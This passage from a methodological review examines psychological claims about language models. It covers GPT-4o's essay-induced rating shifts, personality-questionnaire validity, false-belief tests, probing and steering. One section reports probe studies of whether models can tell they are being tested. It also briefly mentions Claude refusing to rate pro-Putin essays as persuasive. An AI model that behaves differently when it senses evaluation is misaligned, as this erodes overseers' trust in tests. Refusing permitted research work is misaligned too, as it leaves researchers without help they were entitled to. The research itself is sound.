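After the essay, the researchers sent the same message in every conversation. They introduced an unrelated task and asked the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". The model then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could affect another.

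GPT-4o's verbal and numerical ratings sometimes did not match. For example, it described Putin as between "slightly" and "somewhat" bad, which is 2.5 on the scale, but gave him 3.5. Lehr and colleagues had not planned for this, so they averaged the two and also reported each separately. They then combined the four ratings into one score, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across each study.

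In the first study, the average score was 1.04 after a pro-Putin essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after an anti-Putin essay. The second study gave these averages:

| Essay | No Choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Anti-Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between pro and anti | 1.759 | 2.322 |

Each pro- or anti-Putin average differed from its control (p < 0.0001). The gap between the pro- and anti-Putin averages was 0.563 larger under Choice, with a standard error of 0.090 (p < 0.001). The shift from control was larger under Choice after both pro-Putin (p < 0.001) and anti-Putin essays (p = 0.005). These two results were significant with each of the verbal, numerical and averaged scores.

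The gap between ratings after pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays was 3.2 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice of essay and 4.2 when it did. Lehr and colleagues call these effects "enormous" by human standards, but dividing by the small spread of a single model's answers inflates them. The raw differences are easier to judge. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher.

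Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self" and credit it with "kernels of a human-like motivational drive toward cognitive consistency". They say that the results are not evidence of consciousness or free will.

### What the tests and the controls establish

The tests leave little doubt that the output distributions differ. Even the effect of choice, the smaller of the two main findings, is more than six standard errors from zero.

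The design also gives good reason to think that the prompts caused the differences. Lehr and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory feature and started a new conversation each time. In pilot studies they had noticed that GPT-4o's ratings varied by day and by account, so they collected conversations in groups of six, one for each prompt, from the same account on the same day. They discarded and reran the rare conversations in which the model refused part of the task, so the results cover only conversations in which it complied.

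The claim covers GPT-4o as the ChatGPT website served it in late 2024. The Harvard Gazette mentions replications with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, which extend the claim to other leaders. Lehr told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that whether other language models would show the same effects was an open question. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) tests GPT-4o and four other models for dissonance, but it does so by presenting contradictory or changing prompts and looking for hedging, excessive justification or sudden changes of position. Its results therefore cannot confirm or refute an effect of choosing an essay.

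### Whether choice was the feature that mattered

Lehr and colleagues changed more than choice between their prompts, although they write that they held everything else constant. The Choice prompt also explains which essays the researchers need and mentions both sides in its final request. The No-Choice prompt gives no reason, uses the words "must" and "I insist", and names only one side in its request. Any of these differences might have changed the later ratings.

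The manipulation follows common practice in research on people, who would probably find it odd to be offered a free choice but asked for a particular essay without a reason. A model can receive any combination of sentences, so the offer of a choice and the reason are easy to separate. Another prompt could order a pro-Putin essay and explain that the researchers already had enough anti-Putin ones. If the ratings after that prompt matched those under Choice, the difference would be due to the stated need, and the offer of a choice would be irrelevant.

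The 900 conversations cannot settle this, because they contain only one pair of wordings for pro-Putin essays and one pair for anti-Putin essays, and the two pairs are almost identical except for which side the essay takes.

The pilot studies suggest that the wording matters. Lehr and colleagues report twelve of them. Most supported the main results, but a few did not support the effect of choice as clearly, especially those with weaker versions of the manipulation. The first pilot had 50 conversations per condition, slightly different prompts and a single rating, of Putin's overall leadership:

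| Essay | No Choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | 5.24 | 5.14 |
| Control | 3.98 | 3.97 |
| Anti-Putin | 2.88 | 2.10 |

In the pilot, choice had a large effect after anti-Putin essays and no significant effect after pro-Putin ones. In the final study, the increases over the controls were nearly equal, at 0.29 for pro-Putin essays and 0.27 for anti-Putin ones. Unlike the final study, the pilot was also run with ChatGPT's memory on and without an instruction to ignore the essay, so the change in the pattern does not prove that the new wording caused it. Still, it would be surprising if one stable response to choice produced both sets of results.

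Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, give a general reason to expect this kind of problem. They studied simulated customers deciding whether to buy a product at a stated price. When a shop randomly varies a price, its customers and competitors stay the same, but when a researcher changes the price in a prompt, the model may also fill in unstated details differently, such as the prices of competing products or the product's past price.

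Let p be the price and u the unstated facts. The shop's experiment and the simulated one then estimate different averages:

shop: Σᵤ share(p, u) × P(u)

simulation: Σᵤ share(p, u) × P(u | p)

In the simulation, unlike in the shop, the probability of each set of facts depends on the randomly chosen price. Suppose 40% of customers would buy a drink at $2, and 25% would buy it at $3 if nothing else changed. If a price of $3 also suggests that rival drinks are expensive, 35% of the simulated customers might buy it. The researcher would see a drop of 5 percentage points instead of 15. Gui and Toubia did find that simulated customers responded implausibly little to price.

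A researcher can state more of the missing facts in the prompt, but Gui and Toubia warn that the model may then give those facts more weight than a real customer would. They also consider telling the model how the experiment sets the price, so that it no longer infers other facts from a high price.

In its subtitle, *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls an experiment simulated with a language model "an observational study". That description fits the simulated customer, whose circumstances can change along with the price, as they might in ordinary sales records, but not the model, because the researcher intervened on the prompt and this changed the answers.

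The essay experiment is open to the same objection. A user who offers a choice and explains what would help may suggest a different kind of person from one who writes "I insist", with different purposes and expectations about later answers. Lehr and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They told the model to ignore the essay because they worried that asking for a positive one might suggest that the user liked Putin and wanted agreement. But the instruction was the same in all conditions, and the earlier wording was still in the context when the model gave its ratings.

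### Which process produced the shift

Lehr and colleagues consider in detail one rival process, which they call a *context window effect*. The context window is the text a model can use to compute the next token, including earlier conversation. After 600 words praising Putin, further praise may simply be a more likely continuation. Lehr told PsyPost that he had originally expected this process to explain the whole result.

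Lehr and colleagues accept that it may explain much of the shift. The gap between pro- and anti-Putin ratings was 2.322 with choice and 1.759 without it, so most of the shift (76%) does not depend on choice. People usually change their attitudes little, if at all, when they have no choice about which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues call this difference from human studies atypical and suggest that it may reflect a second pathway, separate from imitating human psychology.

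Their reply to the context explanation rests on the remaining 24%. They argue that if positive text merely makes more positive text likely, it should make no difference whether the model had a choice. The wording of the prompts strengthens this reply. The No-Choice prompt for a pro-Putin essay contains more one-sided language than the Choice prompt, so if tone simply carried over, the shift should have been larger without choice, but it was smaller.

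But the essays themselves might have differed. Because the model's weights are fixed, the opening prompt can affect the later ratings only by changing the essay the model writes or by changing the ratings that follow a given essay. To test the first possibility, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four qualities. Adjusting for Claude's ratings lowered the effect of choice only from 0.563 to 0.528. The anti-Putin essays were also slightly less negative under Choice, so their tone cannot explain why the ratings that followed were more negative.

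This check makes differences in essay quality an unlikely explanation, but four ratings capture only a small part of a 600-word essay. The average clarity ratings were all between 6.8 and 7.0 out of 7, which left little room to distinguish the essays. Claude had also refused in an early pilot to rate pro-Putin essays as persuasive, so the researchers instead asked how satisfying the argument would be to someone who shared the writer's views. A more direct check would swap the essays, so that those written under orders appear after the Choice prompt and vice versa. This would test whether the effect of choice depends on the essay or the prompt.

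Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to the whole comparison. They point out that the context window is part of how the model works and that every effect of a prompt passes through it. In their view, it makes no sense to reject a context effect in favour of an analog of selfhood, because selfhood would describe a context effect at another level. They add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt often have large effects, and that Lehr and colleagues give no evidence that the effect of choice is any different.

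This objection is correct about the mechanism but slightly unfair to the original argument. Lehr and colleagues used "context window effect" to mean only that positive text leads to more positive text, and that explanation does fail to predict the effect of choice. But they were wrong to treat its failure as support for one particular alternative, because a model's response to the words "I insist" can depend on much more than whether the words are positive or negative.

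Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times with a new condition, in which the user's message supplied the essay. They used the chat website, then direct requests through OpenAI's programming interface, and finally a single block of text with each part labelled as written by the model or by the user. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in every condition, even when the model had not written the essay, so that shift does not require a process that reconciles the model's opinions with its own behaviour. But the first study had no condition in which the model was ordered to write an essay, so these experiments do not test whether the effect of choice also occurs when the user supplies the essay.

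The model may also have learned how people behave and reproduced it. Its training text describes people who volunteer for a cause and then speak well of it, and others who complain about what someone made them say. It probably also includes textbook accounts of dissonance experiments. A model that continues a conversation in a typical way might therefore give more extreme ratings after a voluntary essay than after a forced one. A novelist can likewise give a volunteer and a conscript different opinions without feeling any pressure to be consistent.

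Lehr and colleagues partly accept this. They say the effects most likely reflect "emergent mimicry" of people, and that the pattern must come at least partly from language. They found it surprising because, as Lehr told the Harvard Gazette, nobody had known that dissonance was embedded in language the way biases about social groups are. That makes the result interesting, but it does not show whether the model learned a process that makes its opinions consistent or only what people in such situations tend to say.

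The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Shift after an ordered essay | Larger shift after a choice | Shift after the user's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like dissonance alone | Little or none | Yes | Little or none |
| Carry-over of tone alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carry-over plus dissonance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry-over plus learned descriptions of people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
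| Carry-over plus another meaning of the wording | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results rule out the two simple explanations but are compatible with all three combinations. In Meehl's terms, the theory of human-like consistency passed its test only with an added assumption about carry-over, and rival theories pass with the same assumption. Running the same six prompts another 900 times would not distinguish between these theories.

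### Whether the process deserves its human name

Lehr and colleagues changed "cognitive consistency" in their preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance" in the published article's. Cognitive consistency is the broader term and covers any tendency to bring attitudes into line with behaviour. Dissonance is one explanation of that tendency. Research on people links dissonance to discomfort and physical arousal, which a language model cannot experience, according to the preprint.

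Dissonance also normally requires a conflict between an attitude and an action. In the first pilot, GPT-4o's average leadership rating after a control essay was almost exactly 4, the point labelled "neither good nor bad". Neither essay contradicted a strong opinion, whereas the classic experiments ask people to argue for something they oppose. Self-perception theory fits a neutral starting point better, because a person with no firm opinion may infer one from an essay they chose to write. Even if a researcher accepted that a human-like process was at work, they would still have to decide whether it was dissonance or self-perception.

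The phrase "functional analog" may mean only that GPT-4o's ratings respond to an offer of choice in the same direction as people's attitudes do. In that case, assuming choice was the feature that mattered, the phrase restates the experimental result without explaining it. Or it may mean that the model represents itself as an agent and adjusts its ratings to suit what that agent has done. That would explain the result, but ratings alone do not show that the model contains such a representation. Evidence for it would have to come from tests of what the ratings measure and from interventions on the model's internal workings.

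Lehr and colleagues' argument for the more ambitious reading is that if an agent's choice changes the effect, there must be an agent, at least as a point of reference. But the experiment varied the words "freely choose" and "must", and a model can respond to a description of an agent without being that agent.

*Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) rejects the accusation that the original paper treated GPT-4o as human. It points out that the paper described the model as mimicking dissonance and denied that the results indicate sentience. It also presents new data, which it argues invalidate the critics' evidence. Cummins and colleagues had called the paper a demonstration of its authors' biases rather than the model's. Part of this dispute is about tone, since both sides agree that the experiment does not show human experience in a machine. They still disagree about whether the results favour an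 analog of selfhood over any other description.

The wording was less careful in public, where Banaji, a senior member of the team, told the Harvard Gazette that the shift was much larger when GPT "believed that it had written the essay by freely choosing it". Psychologists who manipulate choice in people often check whether the manipulation worked by asking participants how free they felt. The materials for the GPT-4o studies contain no such question. Even if they had, the answer would have been another sample of text from the same model, and the researchers would have needed a separate argument to treat it as a report of a belief.

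## What evidence would support a psychological explanation

Nobody can observe extraversion directly, even in people. Psychologists infer it from what people say and do, and they have to justify the inference. A property inferred this way is called a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the accumulated evidence that a score means what the researcher takes it to mean.

Lin uses a causal definition of validity from Borsboom and collaborators, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists in the respondent and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. A questionnaire that meets both conditions for people may meet neither for a language model. A model will give a rating for "I worry about the future" whether or not it has anything like worry, so getting a score is not evidence that the score measures anything.

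The professional standards for psychological testing list five kinds of evidence: the content of the test, the process that produces the answers, the internal structure of the answers, their relation to other behaviour, and the consequences of using the scores. On content, a study that uses only trolley problems covers a small part of moral reasoning. Consequences matter because a false finding of psychopathic traits could lead a developer to spend money on a problem that does not exist. All five kinds of evidence depend on the measure being reasonably stable.

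### Stability under equivalent wording

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measure when nothing relevant has changed. It limits how well a score can predict anything else, because the correlation between a score and a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.40 therefore caps the correlation at 0.63.

Psychologists often check reliability by giving people the same questionnaire again some weeks later. This check is weak for a model because a fixed model at temperature zero repeats nearly the same answers whatever they mean. A harder test is to change the wording or layout of the questions while keeping their meaning. Lin describes a study in which GPT models judged moral dilemmas and seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving humans over animals. Oh and Demberg then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)",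 and many of these preferences reversed.

*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) applies a similar test to personality questionnaires. It requires that answers not depend on the order of the options, and concludes that models' self-assessments are too unreliable to measure personality.

Some measures are more stable. Lin cites work by Huang and collaborators in which GPT-3.5's personality scores varied less across thousands of prompt variations than scores vary among people, and stayed stable for about four months. Lin suggests that familiar questionnaire items may trigger the same associations from the training text each time. A stable trait would also produce stable scores, so stability alone can't show which explanation is right.

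### Agreeing with opposite statements

Personality questionnaires usually include items worded in opposite directions, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used such items to test whether models respond to what a statement means or tend to agree regardless of content. They gave a 50-item questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online.

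Each answer s runs from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). For items worded in the reverse direction, they replaced s with 6 − s, so that a high score always meant more of the trait. They then calculated

agree bias = average score on normal items − average score on reversed items

A consistent respondent scores about the same on both kinds of item, so the bias is near zero, as it was for the average person. A program that always answers 5 has a bias of 5 − 1 = 4. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had a bias of 1.5.

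A bias of 1.5 can change a personality score considerably. Suppose a model gives "I am extraverted" a 4 and "I am introverted" a 3.5, which becomes 2.5 after reversal. Its extraversion score would be 3.7 on a ten-item scale with eight normal items and two reversed ones, but 2.8 if two were normal and eight reversed.

The biases of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 differed significantly from people's (p < 0.005). GPT-4's did not, though it was larger than 89% of people's. These p-values compare each model's single score with the spread of scores among people, so collecting more answers from the model would not have made them smaller. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training on human feedback, if raters prefer a model that agrees with them. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may have less of this bias.

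### Internal structure

People who say they make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends easily. *Factor analysis* identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together in this way, and attributes each group to a common cause, or factor. A test of five traits should yield five factors, each linked to the items written for one trait.

Sühr and colleagues gave the three models a different 60-item questionnaire covering five traits. They had each model answer as 100 characters, each described in a few short statements such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily." None of the models' answers reproduced the five clean groups of items found in people's answers.

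They also measured how well the expected structure fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is acceptable. The results below come from the version in which the model could see its earlier answers. The last column shows the fit when each trait can have three narrower parts, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion.

| Respondents | Internal consistency | Fit of five traits | Fit with three parts per trait |
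|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The simple five-trait structure does not fit people well either (their 0.71 comes from the 50-item questionnaire). But adding the narrower parts brings the fit close to acceptable for people and leaves it far below that level for all three models.

Internal consistency, here Cronbach's alpha, is a common measure of reliability, and 0.7 or more usually counts as acceptable. Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit to the five traits. Alpha depends mainly on the number of items k and the average correlation r between them:

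alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.57 give an alpha of 0.94, regardless of why they correlate. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha gives no useful information about reliability when the assumed structure does not fit the data.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared the answers of 365 people from the UK with about 400 completed questionnaires from each of three GPT models. One questionnaire had 60 items on six personality traits, and the other had 42 items on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. The researchers drew the temperature for each request at random between 0 and 1.

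Factor analysis was impossible for GPT-4 Turbo because the model gave the same answer to some items every time. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait items had too little shared variation to justify the analysis. On the six-trait questionnaire, people's answers formed roughly the expected groups, but the models' answers did not. For both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, so it reflected how the items were phrased rather than a trait.

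These failures are weaker evidence against model personality than they seem. The six factors describe how people differ, so there is no reason to expect them in repeated answers from a single respondent. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that they had to treat each model as a population. Sühr and colleagues added variation by having models portray characters, but their results concern how well a model does this, not whether it has a personality of its own.

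The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. Lin describes two methods that produced more coherent results. Ye and collaborators inferred values from text that models wrote freely, and largely recovered the circular arrangement of values that Schwartz's theory predicts for people. Lee and collaborators asked models to choose actions in detailed scenarios, and found the expected strong negative relation between agreeableness and dark traits.

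### Measurement invariance

Comparing a model's score with a human average requires an additional assumption. Suppose a person's answer to an item depends on a trait w as follows:

answer = 3.0 + 0.5 × w + error

Suppose training has made a model favour pleasant answers, so that its formula starts at 3.8 instead of 3.0. A model with a trait level of 0 will average 3.8, the same as a person with a trait level of 1.6. With enough answers, a test would show a highly significant difference between this model and the average person, although both have a trait level of 0.

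*Measurement invariance* means that respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to:

F(x | w, group) = F(x | w)

Here F is the cumulative distribution of the answers x. Researchers test invariance by checking first that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups, then that the slopes (0.5 in the example) are equal, and then that the starting values (3.0 and 3.8) are equal. All three must hold before they can interpret a difference between averages as a difference in the trait. For ratings with only a few categories, Lin asks for the equivalent condition on the thresholds between categories.

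Neither Sühr and colleagues nor Peereboom and colleagues could run the full test, because it requires the expected structure to fit each group separately first. The human and model averages in these studies are therefore not comparable as measures of personality.

Peereboom and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored significantly higher than people on sadistic cruelty. A researcher who saw only the averages might have concluded that the model was unsafe. But its cruelty scores had a correlation of 0.40 with its scores for honesty and humility, while the human correlation was −0.33. GPT-4 had a more plausible correlation of −0.22, so a researcher who looked only at these overall scores might have declared the questionnaires valid for GPT-4, although its answers had no sensible factor structure.

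### Predicting other behaviour

If a questionnaire measures extraversion, its scores should predict sociable behaviour outside the questionnaire. Lin reports that models' scores often don't. In one study, a model could score low on extraversion but write highly extraverted responses to open-ended situations. In another, chatbots' self-reported traits correlated only weakly with the traits users perceived in them. Agreeableness was the only consistent exception.

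Lin also cites simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed orders to give a stranger electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no personality prompt. Lin counts this as the opposite of the expected result, but an agreeable character might refuse because it does not want to hurt anyone.

Some measures have predicted text that models wrote later. Lin cites *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) when giving an example of a suitable test, in which a neuroticism score should predict words such as "hate" and "depressed" in a separate writing task. Peereboom and colleagues object that this study judged validity from overall scores without checking the factor structure behind them.

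Ma and collaborators avoided self-report. According to Lin, they adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people link words with good or bad qualities, to measure models' sentiment towards 5,000 neutral words. The scores had correlations above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models wrote later, and so accounted for more than 70% of its variance. This is good evidence of a stable tendency towards positive or negative language, but not of a mood, because the test and the outcome both measure the sentiment of words.

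### How the model reaches an answer

Two respondents can give the same answer for different reasons, and researchers can investigate those reasons by changing the question. The best-known example concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to track what others believe, want and know. In a standard *false-belief task*, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. Someone who understands Sally's belief will say she will look for it in the basket.

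*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kosinski tested models on 40 such tasks. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

A good test of theory of mind should rule out simpler explanations. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, point out that the set of Kosinski's stories they used contained only false beliefs. A model could therefore pass by always naming the place where the character left the object. They added stories in which the character's belief is true, and small changes that Ullman had suggested, such as making a container transparent. They tested 15 models on the resulting 183 questions.

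One change replaced "in" with "on". If the marble is on top of the box instead of inside it, Sally can see it when she returns, so the correct answer changes. Lin reports that GPT-4's accuracy in this study fell from 97.5% to 0%. Guessing between two places would give about 50%, so a score of zero suggests that the model consistently gave the answer that was right for the original story.

*Understanding Large Language Models* notes that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. A model might therefore track beliefs correctly but fail to work out what a character can see. The failure would then be weaker evidence about theory of mind, but the model would still be unreliable at predicting what people believe in such situations.

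The GPT-4 in that experiment was the version from March 2023. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Ullman's altered stories had been public for years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same principles. The reasoning models coped consistently better with changes to the stories and prompts. The researchers attribute this to greater robustness in finding the right answer rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. GPT-4's collapse is therefore no longer a fair description of how the best models perform.

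A model's written reasoning may help show how it reached its answer, but this reasoning is also generated text, and de Haan and colleagues note that it does not always include the model's true reasoning. Varying the question is often more informative. Lin describes a study by Strachan and collaborators that used stories in which someone says something tactless without knowing a relevant fact. Llama 2 outperformed both people and GPT-4, but it turned out to answer almost every time that the speaker did not know, and it failed to adjust when a new version of the story implied that the speaker did. GPT-4, by contrast, gave no definite answer when asked whether the speaker knew, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know.

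### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers with access to these numbers can look for a representation of a construct. In one form of *probing*, they average the activations for each of two kinds of prompt and subtract one average from the other to get a *direction*. If new prompts of the two kinds also separate along this direction, researchers can use it to read the property that distinguishes them from the activations.

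A property may be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can add the corresponding direction to the activations while the model answers, a technique called *steering*, and check whether the answers change as predicted.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, used both techniques to study the *realization effect*. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and fewer after a realized loss, which they have settled. Walsh and Barkett first collected 54,450 answers from several models under 11 conditions. Each answer gave a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The conditions affected the answers, but larger realized losses increased wagers, the opposite of the human pattern.

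They then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They calculated a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts:

direction = average activations for realized outcomes − average activations for paper outcomes

The direction also separated new prompts, including some that another model had written, so Gemma does represent the difference between paper and realized outcomes.

Most of the direction's apparent association with behaviour came from comparing different kinds of prompt. Prompts one standard deviation further along the direction had wagers 84 francs higher (p < 0.00001), but after adjustment for features such as the topic and the amount of money, the difference was 5 francs (p = 0.78). Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change along the direction and the change in wager was only 0.07.

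Steering gave no clear effect either. If the direction controlled risk-taking, pushing the activations towards "realized" and towards "paper" should have moved wagers in opposite ways. Instead, both raised the average wager, by 7 to 15 francs for "realized" at four strengths and by 12 francs for "paper". The median change was zero every time.

This is evidence against only one proposed mechanism, and Gemma might use the distinction in other ways. Walsh and Barkett steered along one direction at one layer, and at each strength about a quarter of the 648 prompts gave no usable comparison. The models had also failed to reproduce the human effect, so there was no human-like behaviour for the direction to explain. The experiment does show that a researcher can find a clear representation of a psychologically relevant distinction without finding that it affects the choice being studied.

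Probing also depends on the wording of prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines claims about whether models can tell that someone is testing them. To test these claims, researchers calculate a direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then score each model by how well the direction separates new examples. Two published studies had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size.

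Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same. For four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between score and size was 0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another, even though both pairs announced the test in the same words. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. Both published results fell within the range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items, so the wording had a repeatable effect.

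The directions also changed with the pair of framings. Noël compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions from the same pair of framings but different items had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores.

As with ordinary answers, adding test items could not make up for using too few framings. Noël calculated a reliability coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, for comparisons between the models. With one pair of framings it was 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would have raised it to 0.541. Noël concludes only that a score from a single prompt is a poor way to compare models, not that models fail to represent being tested. Measures taken inside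 a model therefore need the same checks for stability as questionnaires.

### Whether a functional description is enough

Lin calls a statistical pattern in a model's output a *measurement phantom* when researchers mistake it for a psychological phenomenon. The concern is that a model can produce the right text through a process very different from the one the psychological term implies. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes functional equivalence, which concerns outputs, from mechanistic equivalence, which concerns processes. On this view, terms from human psychology often mislabel patterns in text.

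For the purposes of their paper, De Haan and colleagues follow Alan Turing in treating a model that acts as if it had a skill as having that skill. On this functional view, a claim that a model has theory of mind means that it will predict people's beliefs correctly in a wide range of situations. There is a good case for this approach. Psychologists also infer people's traits from their behaviour, usually without knowing the mechanism, and a description that predicts what a model will do in new settings is useful whatever produces the behaviour.

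The two positions are closer than they sound, because Lin accepts *computational analogs*, which keep a construct's theoretical role without assuming a human mechanism. Conscientiousness in a model might mean well-organised answers and careful attention to instructions, without implying effort or self-discipline. Lin recommends a plain label for the measured behaviour by default, and an explicit analog label if there is an argument for continuity with the human construct. He reserves the human term for cases where measurement equivalence has been demonstrated. Under this rule, the essay experiment with GPT-4o would so far support only a label such as "larger rating shift after an offer of choice".

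Lin's workflow for such research has six stages: define the claim, validate the measure, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and report the limits of the result. The evidence required depends on the claim:

| Claim | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| The model can do a research task, such as coding text | Agreement with human coders or known correct answers |
| The model has a stable pattern of behaviour | Reliability, internal structure, response process and links to other measures |
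| The model's answers match those of a human population | Reliability, internal structure and links to other measures, plus a match with human data; invariance for direct comparisons of scores |
| The model's process resembles a human one | All the evidence above, plus interventions that test the proposed mechanism |

Failed predictions can refute a functional claim. De Haan and colleagues accept Ullman's altered stories as relevant evidence because a model's responses reveal a lack of real understanding. By their standard, a model that passed ordinary false-belief tasks but failed whenever the character could see the object would lack the general skill. If a sociability score failed to predict sociable behaviour in new tasks, it would not justify calling the model sociable.

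Lin's charge that a particular finding is a phantom can also be wrong. Under the workflow's standards, researchers could refute it for a behavioural pattern by showing that the measure stays stable under rewording, has a coherent structure and predicts behaviour in new settings. To show that the process behind the pattern resembles a human one, they would also need to change the proposed mechanism and find that behaviour changes as predicted.

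Part of the disagreement would remain even then. Lin says that human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a persistent self and bodily consequences of threat. If those are part of the definition, no pattern of answers can show that a model is anxious, however well the answers predict behaviour. A functional account can become equally hard to refute if its defenders blame every failure on the test, as they could with the transparent bag. They can avoid this by stating in advance which changes to a story the model should be able to handle.
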